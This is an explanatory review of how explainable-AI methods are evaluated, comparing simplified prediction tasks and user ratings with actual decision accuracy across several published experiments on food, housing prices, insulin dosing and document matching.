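# Whether simplified tasks and user ratings predict decisions made with AI explanations

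## Explanations, decisions and the ways of testing them

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that develops ways to show people why an AI system produced a given output. One of its main uses is AI-assisted decision-making, in which an AI system recommends and a person decides. For example, a judge reads an AI system's estimate of the risk that a defendant will offend again, then grants or refuses bail. A doctor sees a prediction that a patient will soon be back in hospital and plans the care accordingly. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes the hope that adding an explanation will help the person responsible know when to trust the recommendation and when to be sceptical.

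Researchers have tested AI explanations in several ways, many of which don't ask participants to make a decision. Instead, participants guess what the AI will output or rate how much they trust or like an explanation. Experiments can check whether these results carry over to decisions.

### One loan, several explanations

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) used records from Lending Club, a platform on which individuals lent money to other individuals. They reduced each loan application to six facts: the borrower's monthly income and credit score, the interest rate, the loan amount, the repayment period in months and the monthly instalment. An AI system recommended lending or refusing, and the participant made the decision. The researchers made the AI right on eight of the 12 applications that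 counted and wrong on the other four, so a participant who always agreed with it would get two thirds right.

An explanation here is information presented with a recommendation and meant to show why the AI made it. Feature attribution, among the most common kinds, scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. For example, an applicant's credit score may have counted heavily against them and their income slightly in their favour. The scores usually appear as highlighted words for a text and as a heatmap for an image. Two methods of computing them, LIME and SHAP, recur throughout the literature. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). As *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) summarises it, LIME samples inputs close to the one in question, collects the model's predictions for them and fits a simple weighted sum, whose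 large weights mark the important features. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a payout fairly among players. According to *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019), the players are the features and the payout is the gap between this prediction and the average one.

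Other kinds of explanation take different forms. The system can show similar examples, such as four earlier borrowers with similar figures and the outcomes of their loans. It can state a rule (refuse if the credit score is below 600 and the loan runs for more than three years), or list what it recognised in the input, such as the ingredients in a photograph of a meal. A counterfactual names a change that would have reversed the output, for example that the system would have recommended lending if the applicant had another $500 of monthly income. Written reasons justify the output in ordinary sentences, and language models now produce them on request.

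Any of these explanations can misdescribe the model. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that methods applied to a finished model approximate it with something simpler and can disagree with one another, and that users cannot verify the explanations they see.

### Three levels of evaluation

Researchers can check a loan recommendation against how the loan turned out, but they have no correct explanation to compare with LIME's. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) responded to this difficulty in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* by sorting the possible tests into three levels, a scheme researchers still use.

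In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task. For example, loan officers decide on applications with the help of explanations, and the researcher checks whether they decide better. Doshi-Velez and Kim had domain experts in mind, and allowed for a shortened version of the experts' task. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) also uses the term for evaluations with lay people when the system is meant for them.

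Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people and simplifies the task, while trying to preserve its essence. Doshi-Velez and Kim give three examples. Participants may see two explanations and pick the better one. They may see an input with an explanation and predict the model's output, which is forward simulation. Or they may see the output as well and work out what would have to change in the input to alter it, which is counterfactual simulation. (The last term has since shifted a little: in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) it means predicting the output for an altered input after studying the original case.)

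In functionally grounded evaluation, a researcher computes a formal property of the explanation, such as how few features it uses or how closely it matches the model, without involving human participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the type of model being explained.

The term "proxy tasks" has two meanings. Doshi-Velez and Kim used it for tests without people. Buçinca et al. and Bansal et al. use it for simplified tasks that people perform in place of the real decision, chiefly forward simulation. The second meaning is now more useful.

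Forward simulation differs from an actual decision task in how it is scored. A participant in forward simulation earns a point for matching the AI, even when the AI is wrong, whereas in the decision task she earns a point for being right. Suppose the AI gives the correct recommendation for 80 of 100 loans. A participant who predicts all 100 recommendations has a perfect forward-simulation score, but if she then follows them all as a lender, she decides 80 loans correctly, the same number as the AI alone.

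Cost is a major reason the middle level is so popular among researchers who test with people. Trained experts are busy, and Doshi-Velez and Kim note that lay participants are cheaper and more numerous. Jakubik and colleagues recruited 121 people through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, for a base payment of $1.50 each, and required no expertise in lending. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) reports that 87% of quantitative user studies of explanations were aimed at lay users and 5% at experts of any kind. Many lay participants are crowd workers, and *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) observes that they often want to finish quickly because they work for the money.

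Most papers on explainable AI include no experiment with people, not even a simple one. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a database and found 18,254 papers on the subject. Only 253 used words in the title or abstract that suggested a test with people, and 128 of those, 0.7% of the total, had run one. The true share is surely higher, since the search missed papers that ran a user study but didn't mention it in the title or abstract. An earlier survey of 312 papers, cited in the 2024 field study, put the share at 22%.

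### The two assumptions

Anyone who uses proxy tasks or subjective measures to choose explanations for real use makes at least one of two assumptions. The first is that the explanation that best helps people predict what the AI will do will also best help them make decisions. The second is that explanations people trust, prefer or call helpful will lead them to better decisions. Buçinca and colleagues doubted both assumptions and tested them by using the same styles of explanation in a proxy task and a decision task.

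There is a reasonable case for the first assumption, since someone who can predict a model's outputs may also learn where it goes wrong, which a decision-maker needs to know. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) doubt that skill at predicting outputs is either necessary or sufficient for deciding well, because people rarely have to do this at work. Buçinca and colleagues add that forward simulation requires participants to study the explanation, while someone making a decision can ignore it.

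Trust matters because people may disregard a system they distrust. But a lender needs to trust the AI more when it is right and less when it is wrong, and a single trust rating cannot show whether she does. Many studies use even cruder questions. Suh and colleagues found that many papers with human participants asked little more than whether they thought the method was explainable, yes or no. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues similarly criticize studies that ask which explanation is "better" without specifying a goal it should serve. They consider it an open question how to design simplified tasks that capture what real uses require.

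The first assumption is still in common use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) scores explanations by training a second model to predict the outputs of the model being explained, and measuring how much the explanations improve its accuracy. It uses this improvement to estimate how useful the explanations are to people, because earlier work found the two to be correlated. The test is two steps removed from a person's decision, since it uses a model instead of a person and has that model predict outputs rather than make decisions.

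### Counting the team's right and wrong decisions

Some simple accounting makes the experiments comparable. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the AI's recommendation is right. Let *c* be the person's final accuracy on those cases, and *w* the person's final accuracy on the cases where the AI is wrong. The accuracy of person and AI together is then

*A* = *pc* + (1 − *p*)*w*

The AI alone scores *p*. The team therefore beats the AI only if *pc* + (1 − *p*)*w* > *p*. Subtracting *pc* from both sides gives

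(1 − *p*)*w* > *p*(1 − *c*)

The left side is the share of all cases in which the AI was wrong and the person was right. The right side is the share in which the AI was right and the person was wrong. So the person has to correct the AI's errors in more cases than she rejects its good recommendations.

Suppose an AI is right about 80 of 100 loan applications. A lender working with it decides 72 of those 80 correctly (*c* = 0.9) and 6 of the other 20 (*w* = 0.3), for a total of 78. She corrected six of the AI's errors but rejected eight of its correct recommendations, so the AI would have done better alone. If she had rejected only four, the total would have been 82.

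The inequality also shows why a good AI is hard to improve on. It can be rearranged as *w* > (1 − *c*) × *p*/(1 − *p*). The factor *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1 when the AI is right half the time, 4 when it is right 80% of the time and 9 when it is right 90% of the time.

Complementary performance means that the team does better than both the AI alone and the person alone. If the lender scores 65 unaided, her 78 with the AI is a large improvement, but it isn't complementary because the AI alone scores at least as high.

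Overreliance means accepting the AI's recommendation when it is wrong; *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) pairs it with under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice. When there are only two options, as in a loan decision, the rate of overreliance is 1 − *w*, because rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the right answer. With more options, the person must still find the right answer after rejecting the AI's. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who rejected a wrong suggestion on questions where the AI had low confidence were correct only 28.9% of the time. Some experimenters define overreliance more narrowly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) records people's answers before and after they see the advice, which separates those who give up a right answer for bad advice from those who were already wrong.

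How often people follow an AI is, by itself, a poor measure of how well they decide. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that is right in seven cases out of ten and a person who follows it in seven out of ten. If the person follows it only in the seven cases where it is right, the final accuracy is 100%. If the person rejects three correct recommendations and follows all three wrong ones, it is 40%.

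### Why the comparison needs an AI-only baseline

Suppose the lender who scores 65 unaided scores 78 when she sees the AI's recommendation with an explanation. The recommendation alone might have caused the entire gain. An experiment needs an AI-only baseline to measure what the explanation contributed. In this condition, people see the recommendation, perhaps with the AI's confidence, but no explanation.

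Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise a well-known surgical study by Lundberg and colleagues because no participant saw the AI's predictions without explanations. Five anaesthesiologists judged from past records whether patients were at risk of hypoxaemia, a dangerous fall in blood oxygen, either unaided or with the AI's prediction and SHAP explanations. They did better with the AI, but without that comparison the study gives no evidence on what the explanations added. It also did not find complementary performance, because the doctors with the explained AI did worse than the AI alone. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Bansal and colleagues list 0.66 for the doctors alone, 0.78 for the doctors with the explained AI and 0.81 for the AI alone.

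The AI-only baseline isolates the explanation's effect, but a gain over that baseline still needs to be split into *c* and *w*. Schoeffer and colleagues show why by considering a person who cannot tell good recommendations from bad and accepts a fixed share *a* of both. Then *c* = *a* and *w* = 1 − *a*, and the team's accuracy is (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*a*. If the AI is right more than half the time, accuracy rises with *a* but never exceeds *p*. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, blindly accepting 70% of its recommendations gives 58% accuracy, and accepting 90% gives 66%. An explanation that only made people more compliant would therefore appear to improve their decisions.

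The same thing can happen to the lender. Suppose she scored 78 with the recommendation alone, and adding an explanation makes her more inclined to agree, so that *c* rises to 0.95 and *w* drops to 0.15. She now scores 76 + 3 = 79, one point higher, but catches half as many of the AI's errors as before.

Jakubik and colleagues saw signs of this kind of compliance, with no gain to offset it, in their lending pilot, which did include an AI-only condition. When participants also saw the profit or loss that the AI predicted for each option, they tended to follow its recommendations more often, especially the wrong ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the two effects another way, by revealing the prediction and the explanation at different stages of the same decision. Bansal and colleagues set a stricter standard by including the AI's confidence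 in the baseline. Participants can already see from a 55% confidence score that a recommendation to lend is doubtful, so an explanation is useful only if it helps them decide better than they would with the score alone.

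## The same explanations tested on a simplified task and on a real decision

Buçinca and colleagues showed two groups of people the same plates of food and the same two styles of explanation. One group predicted what an AI would conclude about each plate, a task called forward simulation. The other group made their own judgment about each plate, with the AI's recommendation in view.

### Guessing and deciding about the same plates

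For each of 24 photographs, the question was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. The researchers simulated the AI and set it to be right on 18 plates and wrong on six.

One style of explanation showed four other plates that the AI considered similar. The researchers call this style inductive because people have to work out for themselves what the examples have in common. The other style listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. They call it deductive because people apply general facts about ingredients to the plate. Either style could reveal an AI error. When the AI mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon, a participant could see the wrong foods in its list. When it mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, a participant could notice that the example photographs showed a different dish. Everyone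 who received explanations saw similar plates in one half of the session and ingredient lists in the other, with three AI errors in each half.

People in the guessing task also saw the plate's true fat content, because the researchers wanted to measure how well they understood the AI, not how much they knew about nutrition. The researchers recruited 200 people for this task through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and kept the 183 who could answer common-sense questions such as what colour the sky is. For the decision task, they kept 102 of 113 people. Of these 102, 18 worked without AI, 19 saw only its recommendation and 65 saw the recommendation with explanations.

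| Task | Measure | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the AI's answer | Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| | Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| | Correct guesses | 64% | 64% |
| | Correct guesses when the AI erred | 40% | 41% |
| Deciding with the AI's help | Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| | Share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| | Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
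| | Correct decisions when the AI erred | 63% | 48% |

In their ratings, people who guessed the AI's answers trusted and preferred the AI that showed similar plates, while people who made decisions trusted and preferred the one that listed ingredients. People who made decisions also overrelied more on the AI that listed ingredients, accepting 52% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 37% for the AI that showed similar plates.

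### Why overall accuracy hardly differed

A 15-point gap in catching errors sounds large, yet the deciders' overall accuracy was almost the same with both styles. The formula for the team's accuracy, *A* = *pc* + (1 − *p*)*w*, shows why, with *p* = 0.75 and with *c* and *w* from the last two rows of the table:

Similar plates: 0.75 × 0.78 + 0.25 × 0.63 = 0.74

Ingredient lists: 0.75 × 0.81 + 0.25 × 0.48 = 0.73

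The AI erred on a quarter of the plates, so the 15-point advantage of similar plates on those adds less than four points to the total. Their three-point disadvantage on the rest subtracts more than two.

With a more accurate AI, the ranking would reverse. The two styles tie when 0.15*e* = 0.03(1 − *e*), where *e* is the AI's error rate, which gives *e* = 1/6, or about 17%. Similar plates would lead by 72% to 68% with an AI that errs on 40% of plates, while ingredient lists would lead by 79% to 77% with one that errs on 5%.

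The 17% is a rough estimate, because the three-point difference on correct recommendations was not statistically significant. If the true difference is zero, similar plates are better at every error rate. If it is six points, the two tie at an error rate of 29%. The calculation also assumes that people would respond to a more accurate AI in the same way, and they probably wouldn't. If they still rejected a fifth of the recommendations from an AI that is right 95% of the time, they would reject many correct ones.

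### What the explanations added

Explanations did seem to help in the decision task. People without AI help answered 46% of the questions correctly, close to the 50% expected from guessing. People who saw only the AI's recommendation got 68%, and people who also saw explanations got 74%, about the same as the AI alone (75%).

Participants with explanations could tell some of the AI's wrong recommendations from its correct ones. Averaged over the two explanation styles, they accepted about 80% of the correct recommendations and 45% of the wrong ones, or 71% overall. Accepting 71% at random would have made them right on only 60% of the plates, so blind compliance cannot explain the 74% they achieved. People without the AI did no better than chance, so much of this ability probably came from the explanations.

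The evidence for the six-point gain over the recommendation alone is weaker than it looks. Buçinca and colleagues report a p-value of 0.02, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise about one time in 50 if explanations made no difference. But their test has 2,014 degrees of freedom, which reflects the number of independent observations, and the two groups contained only 84 people. Each person gave 24 answers, 2,016 in all, so the analysis treated every answer as if it came from a different person. The group without explanations had only 19 people, so a few unusually good or bad participants could shift the result. The comparison between similar plates and ingredient lists doesn't have this problem, because the researchers counted people rather than answers.

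### How much the reversal proves

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that results on the proxy task did not predict results on the decision task. Their data support this better for ratings than for accuracy.

The two tasks were separate experiments. The researchers tested the difference in trust within each one but never tested whether the two differences differed from each other. The published statistics allow a rough check. In the guessing task, trust was 0.15 points higher with similar plates, with a standard error (the typical size of chance variation in an estimate) of about 0.06. In the decision task, trust was 0.24 points higher with ingredient lists, with a standard error of about 0.10. Because the differences are in opposite directions, they are 0.39 points apart, with a combined standard error of about 0.12. That is more than three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation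 for the reversal.

Participants guessed the AI's answers equally well with both styles, and the deciders' overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the styles either. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes the experiment the same way, reporting opposite results for trust and no significant difference in how well person and AI performed together. A researcher who had looked only at forward-simulation scores would have correctly expected a tie in overall accuracy.

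The scores did not reflect a difference in how many AI errors people caught. When the AI was wrong, people guessing its answer did equally badly with both styles of explanation, but people making the decision themselves corrected it far more often when the explanation showed similar plates. For a hospital or a bank, this difference could matter more than the total score.

The guessing scores are also strangely low. Participants guessed 64% of the AI's answers correctly. The true fat content was on the screen, so they would have guessed 75% if they had ignored the explanations and assumed the AI was always right. They seem to have often expected the AI to be wrong when it was right.

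Forward simulation, in which people predict an AI's output, is commonly defended as a minimal requirement for explanations. Baer and colleagues, who used it in their own experiment, concede that its results may not carry over to team performance. But they argue that an explanation is unlikely to improve decisions if it cannot help people predict an AI in a controlled setting where they have no prior knowledge to draw on. In the food experiments, people with explanations predicted the AI worse than a simple rule would have, yet people with the same kinds of explanation made better decisions than people without them. These results don't cleanly refute the defence, because nobody did the guessing task without explanations, so the explanations might still have improved the guesses. Most people also know something about food, so they had prior knowledge to draw on.

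The tasks differed in more than the question participants answered. Only the guessers saw the true fat content, and only the deciders saw the recommendation. Guessers earned $2 for about seven minutes, and deciders earned $5 for about ten. The researchers asked about trust at the end of each half in one task and after every four plates in the other. None of these differences looks like an obvious cause of the reversal, but the experiments don't rule them out.

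The "actual" decision was also fairly artificial, since crowd workers judged photographs for a flat fee and their answers didn't affect anyone's diet. The researchers set out to test whether proxy tasks can mislead, and the reversal shows that they can, though a single reversal between two explanation styles can't show how often this happens. The researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and found the same main differences to be significant.

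### When deciders talk about their reasoning

Buçinca and colleagues also invited 11 people, mostly graduate students, to do the decision task in person while thinking aloud. They expected the same preferences as in the online decision task, but the preferences matched those from the guessing task. Eight of the 11 preferred the explanations that showed similar plates, nine said they trusted them more, and ten found them easier to understand.

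The researchers suspect that talking aloud made people examine the explanations, much as guessing does, whereas people deciding online could skip that mental effort. This would explain why the results differed on the same task. It would also be a problem for designers, who often use the think-aloud method to find out how people work with a system, because the method would change the behaviour they want to observe.

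The sample was only eleven people, but if each had a 37% chance of preferring similar plates, as the online deciders did, eight or more would do so only about 2% of the time, so luck is not the most likely explanation. However, graduate students in a laboratory may differ from crowd workers in other ways, and the researchers had no comparison group of students who worked silently.

The comments suggest that, with similar plates, participants often judged the food first and then looked at the examples for confirmation. With ingredient lists, they tended to weigh the list and the recommendation before deciding. One participant found the similar plates reassuring because they implied that the AI had data behind it. Another reasoned that an AI able to recognise steak must know more about its fat content than the participant did.

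Errors did not always damage trust. Participants forgave mistakes that seemed reasonable for an AI, but lost more trust when a mistake seemed inconsistent, such as when an AI that had recognised several desserts failed to recognise another.

Similar plates helped people catch errors online, but this advantage did not appear in the laboratory. Many of the 11 laboratory participants thought errors were easier to spot with similar plates, yet they agreed with wrong recommendations more often in that condition. Some hadn't noticed that the plate differed from the four examples, and others considered it close enough. This result would be unlikely if the only change were that people paid closer attention to the explanations.

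### Apartment prices, with both tasks for the same people

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, had the same people do both tasks on the same cases. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people in all, and registered their hypotheses beforehand. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a model, whose simplest version was short enough to print on the screen:

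price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Some participants saw the formula, which served as the explanation, and others saw only the price it produced. The researchers also varied whether the model used these two features or eight. All four versions gave the same rounded price for the ordinary apartments, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on 10 apartments and then worked through 12 more. For each of these, four groups guessed the model's price, saw that price, and then estimated what the apartment had sold for. A fifth group made estimates without a model.

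People who could see the two-feature formula were by far the best at guessing the model's prices, as expected, since they could do the arithmetic. But their own price estimates were no closer to the model's than those of people who used the eight-feature model without seeing its formula. The model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better on average by following it. On the ten ordinary apartments, every group with a model did better than the group without one but worse than the model alone. Seeing the two-feature formula did not make people's estimates more accurate.

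The researchers chose the last two apartments to make the model fail. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are, so it values a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms at $1,516,000. People with a model priced this apartment higher than people without one, and those who could see the formula gave prices closest to that inflated figure.

The evidence for that harm is limited because it comes from a single three-bathroom apartment that the researchers invented. It has no true price, so they infer from its odd layout that the model's price was too high. The other unusual apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. The two-feature model priced it at $1.19 million, but it sold for $649,000. For that apartment, seeing the formula did not significantly change how far people departed from the model's price. A second experiment,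 with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, produced the same pattern, including the harm on the three-bathroom apartment.

In forward simulation, the visible two-feature formula was clearly the easiest version to predict, but it did not produce better decisions. The visible eight-feature formula was the hardest to predict in both experiments, and people who saw it also made the largest errors in their own estimates. The researchers found this pattern in an analysis they had not planned. Still, a designer who had used forward simulation to rule out the worst presentation would have made the right choice.

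When people do both tasks, their guess may influence their decision. Participants made their own estimates with their guess of the model's price still on the screen. Someone who could see the formula would have entered a high guess for the three-bathroom apartment and might then have kept their own estimate close to it. People who couldn't see the formula tended to guess too low, apparently because they assumed that the model would adjust for the odd layout.

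The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the guessing question to remove this influence. People who saw the formula still stayed closer to the model's unreasonably high prices, so the guess did not fully explain the effect. The researchers also showed half the participants a red message warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message improved estimates overall, and among people who saw it, the formula no longer made a significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the apartment itself.

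The third experiment suggests another reason. Its 1,000 participants priced all 12 apartments before they learned about the model, and then revised their estimates. In this setup, seeing the formula did not make them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In an earlier pilot, participants had instead priced each apartment just before seeing the model's price for it. Those who had seen the two-feature formula on previous apartments gave first estimates closer to the model's price. They seem to have adopted the formula as their own way of valuing apartments. This may help on ordinary cases, but a person who values an apartment exactly as the model does has no independent estimate to check the model's price against.

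Knowing a model well can still help someone find its weak points. The researchers designed the odd apartments after studying the formula and noticing how much weight it gave to bathrooms. They had time to do this and were looking for failures, whereas the participants were trying to price an apartment.

Stated confidence did not predict decisions any better. In the first experiment, people given the visible two-feature model rated their confidence in it a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than people given the hidden eight-feature model rated theirs, but they did not follow it more closely. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was not significant.

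These experiments are stronger evidence than the food study on whether forward simulation predicts decisions, because they were much larger and the same people did both tasks. The researchers acknowledge some limits. All four experiments used one kind of model, one subject area and lay participants. People with the two-feature model could also see six facts about each apartment that the model ignored, so they may have thought it too crude to follow.

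### Insulin doses and drink-driving limits

One condition did better than the others on forward simulation only in the apartment experiments. In the experiment with plates of food, the conditions tied. Two later projects also found ties on the prediction task, but their decision results differed from each other.

van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, asked healthy volunteers to imagine that they had type 1 diabetes and needed to adjust their insulin dose. An AI gave advice based on factors such as exercise, alcohol and temperature. One group saw rules (the advice would have been a normal dose if the temperature had been above 30 degrees), one saw past situations as examples, and one saw no explanation.

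In the first experiment, 45 people studied 18 situations with the AI's advice and then predicted its advice in 30 new ones. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved their predictions. In the second experiment, another 45 people made the dosing decisions themselves, with AI advice that was right two thirds of the time. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved their decisions, but both made people follow the advice more often, even when it was wrong.

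The two tasks gave similar results here, but this is weak evidence. Each group had about 15 people, enough to reliably detect only very large effects, so both experiments could easily have missed a moderate one. The tasks also used slightly different versions of the AI, because the one in the prediction task made no errors.

The first experiment included a second simplified test, in which participants named the factor that had decided the AI's advice. People who had seen rules did this significantly better than the other two groups, but they were no better at predicting the advice, and the rules did not clearly improve their decisions. The two simplified tests therefore gave different results for the same people, and the second would have misled a designer who relied on it. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) treats such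 disagreement as normal. It hypothesizes that explanations that match the model closely are best for spotting whether the model uses a forbidden feature, and that explanations with few features are best for forward simulation under time pressure.

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, found a difference in people's decisions that did not appear in the prediction task. Participants studied 16 cases from an app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, or whether a chemical was safe to handle. Half saw counterfactual explanations, for example that Elliot would have been over the limit if he had drunk on an empty stomach. The rest saw causal explanations with the same content, for example that he was under the limit because he had drunk on a full stomach.

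In one experiment, 177 people then predicted the app's answer for 16 new cases, and did equally well after both kinds of explanation. In another, 173 people imagined that the new cases described themselves and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. Those who had seen counterfactuals made better decisions. While studying the first 16 cases, participants had also rated how helpful each explanation was, and those in the prediction experiment rated counterfactuals significantly higher. The explanation with the higher ratings was therefore the one that led to better decisions, a difference that did not appear in the prediction scores. With the plates of food, the style rated higher in the guessing task was the one people liked less when they made decisions.

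These results should be interpreted with caution because the app's advice was no longer visible when people decided. The experiment therefore tested what they had learned from the advice, not how they used a recommendation in front of them. Also, deciding "better" meant agreeing more often with the app's judgement, which was correct in these two experiments.

Counterfactuals had a small advantage overall, but they made people less cautious. People who had seen them agreed with the app about 15 percentage points more often when it judged the action safe, but about eight points less often when it judged the action unsafe, so they were more willing to drive or to handle the chemical in both situations. Since half the cases were safe and half were not, they were between three and four points more accurate overall, but a driver might well prefer the explanation that made people more careful.

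The two tasks may not disagree. Celar and Byrne tested the effect of the explanation separately in each experiment. A rough comparison based on their published statistics puts the two effects between 1.3 and 1.8 standard errors apart, depending on which explanation did slightly better in the prediction task. Researchers usually require a gap of about two standard errors before they call a difference significant.

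The prediction task was a much better guide to the effect of familiarity. Participants predicted the app's answers correctly 66% of the time for alcohol, which most people know something about, and 56% of the time for chemicals. When they made their own decisions, the figures were 63% and 57%. Two further experiments used an app that was always wrong, and people agreed with it less often on the familiar subject. When predicting its answers, they agreed with it 42% of the time for alcohol and 52% for chemicals. When deciding for themselves, they agreed with it 43% and 53% of the time.

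## What people say about explanations and how well they decide

Researchers often ask people what they think of an explanation, which takes even less effort than asking them to predict an AI's answers. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) covers 90 studies, of which 60 measured trust with surveys or questionnaires and 30 used interviews and observation. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at charts meant to explain an AI, with and without a text written by a language model. The text raised their trust in the AI and their sense of understanding it. These results would matter to a designer if higher ratings predicted better decisions.

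### Three meanings of "ratings predict performance"

The claim that user ratings predict decisions can be about explanation styles, people or cases. For styles, it means that the style with the higher average rating leads to better decisions. For people, it means that those who give higher ratings make better decisions. For cases, it means that people make better decisions on the cases whose explanations they rate higher.

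A designer choosing between two explanations needs the claim about styles. A bank could use the claim about people to find staff who need more training, and the claim about cases to choose which decisions to check.

Any one of these can be true while another is false. Suppose six lenders use an AI, three with each style of explanation:

| Lender | Style of explanation | Rating (1 to 7) | Correct decisions |
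|---|---|---|---|
| A | Similar loans | 3 | 60% |
| B | Similar loans | 4 | 70% |
| C | Similar loans | 5 | 80% |
| D | Written reasons | 4 | 50% |
| E | Written reasons | 5 | 60% |
| F | Written reasons | 6 | 70% |

Within each style, a lender who rates the explanations one point higher is ten percentage points more accurate. Across all six lenders, the correlation between rating and accuracy is 0.45, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People who give higher ratings therefore do tend to decide better here. But the style with the higher ratings does not produce better decisions, because written reasons have a higher average rating than the other style (5 against 4) and a lower average accuracy (60% against 70%). A designer who knew only the correlation might choose written reasons for their ratings and get worse decisions.

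The claim about cases could also be false. Lender C, who decided 80% of her loans correctly, might have given a 5 to every explanation she saw. In that case, her ratings couldn't be used to tell which loans she got wrong.

### Five methods and a model to predict

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) collected ratings and performance data from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of two models. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from a person's records whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

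In the forward-simulation test, students studied 16 examples and predicted the model's output for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the output for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the output for an edited input, first without and then with an explanation of the original output. The gain between rounds measures what the explanations added. Students also rated explanations from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?"

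The next table combines the gains from both tests, in percentage points. The path of edits is a series of small changes that ends when the model's output reverses.

| Method | Reviews: rating | Reviews: gain | Income: rating | Income: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 | 1.0 | 5.36 | 11.3 |
| Rule | 3.86 | 1.7 | 4.99 | 5.0 |
| Similar example | 4.45 | 3.7 | 4.20 | 1.7 |
| Path of edits | 3.85 | −1.9 | 4.61 | 5.3 |
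| All four combined | 4.47 | 3.8 | 5.10 | 0.3 |

These averages bear on the claim about styles, and they are more favorable to ratings than the paper's conclusion that ratings don't predict how effective an explanation is. LIME had the highest rating on the income data and the only statistically significant gain in the table. The correlation between rating and gain is about 0.5 for both models, but with only five methods it would have to reach about 0.88 to be significant. The combination of all four methods is also a reason for caution, because students rated it second on the income data but gained almost nothing from it.

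Hase and Bansal based their conclusion on a test of the claim about cases, checking whether students in the counterfactual test predicted better when they had rated the explanation higher. For the film reviews, raising the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. For the income data, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. They found no evidence of a relationship, but say they haven't ruled one out. At the top of either range, an explanation rated 6 would be associated with roughly 15 points more accuracy than one rated 3, a difference well worth knowing about. The students were also predicting a model's outputs rather than making decisions.

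### Highlights that people called helpful

An editor looking for someone to review a paper may start from a list that software has ranked by similarity. *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler matching task, in which 271 online participants read a summary and chose which of three news articles it came from. A model's similarity score appeared beside each article. One group saw only the scores, as an AI-only baseline.

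Four other groups also saw highlights in the articles. For one group, SHAP marked the words that had raised or lowered the score. For another, a summarising program called BERTSum marked three key sentences. For the other two, the researchers designed methods that marked the sentences closest to each sentence of the summary, one by shared wording and the other by meaning.

On the 12 hard questions, the three articles shared a topic and differed only in small details. The article with the highest score was the right one a third of the time, no better than a random pick. People who saw no highlights answered 46.6% of these questions correctly. SHAP lowered that to 35.2% and BERTSum to 36.7%, while the highlights based on meaning raised it to 58.6%. The highlights based on shared wording also improved accuracy significantly.

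Most people in all four groups said the highlights were helpful, but the highlights helped only two of the groups. The question therefore failed as a test of the claim about styles, because a designer could not have used the answers to tell the helpful highlights from the harmful ones. Participants were in a poor position to judge, because each saw only one kind of highlight and had no session without highlights for comparison. The SHAP group also answered faster than the baseline group, which may have made the highlights seem helpful.

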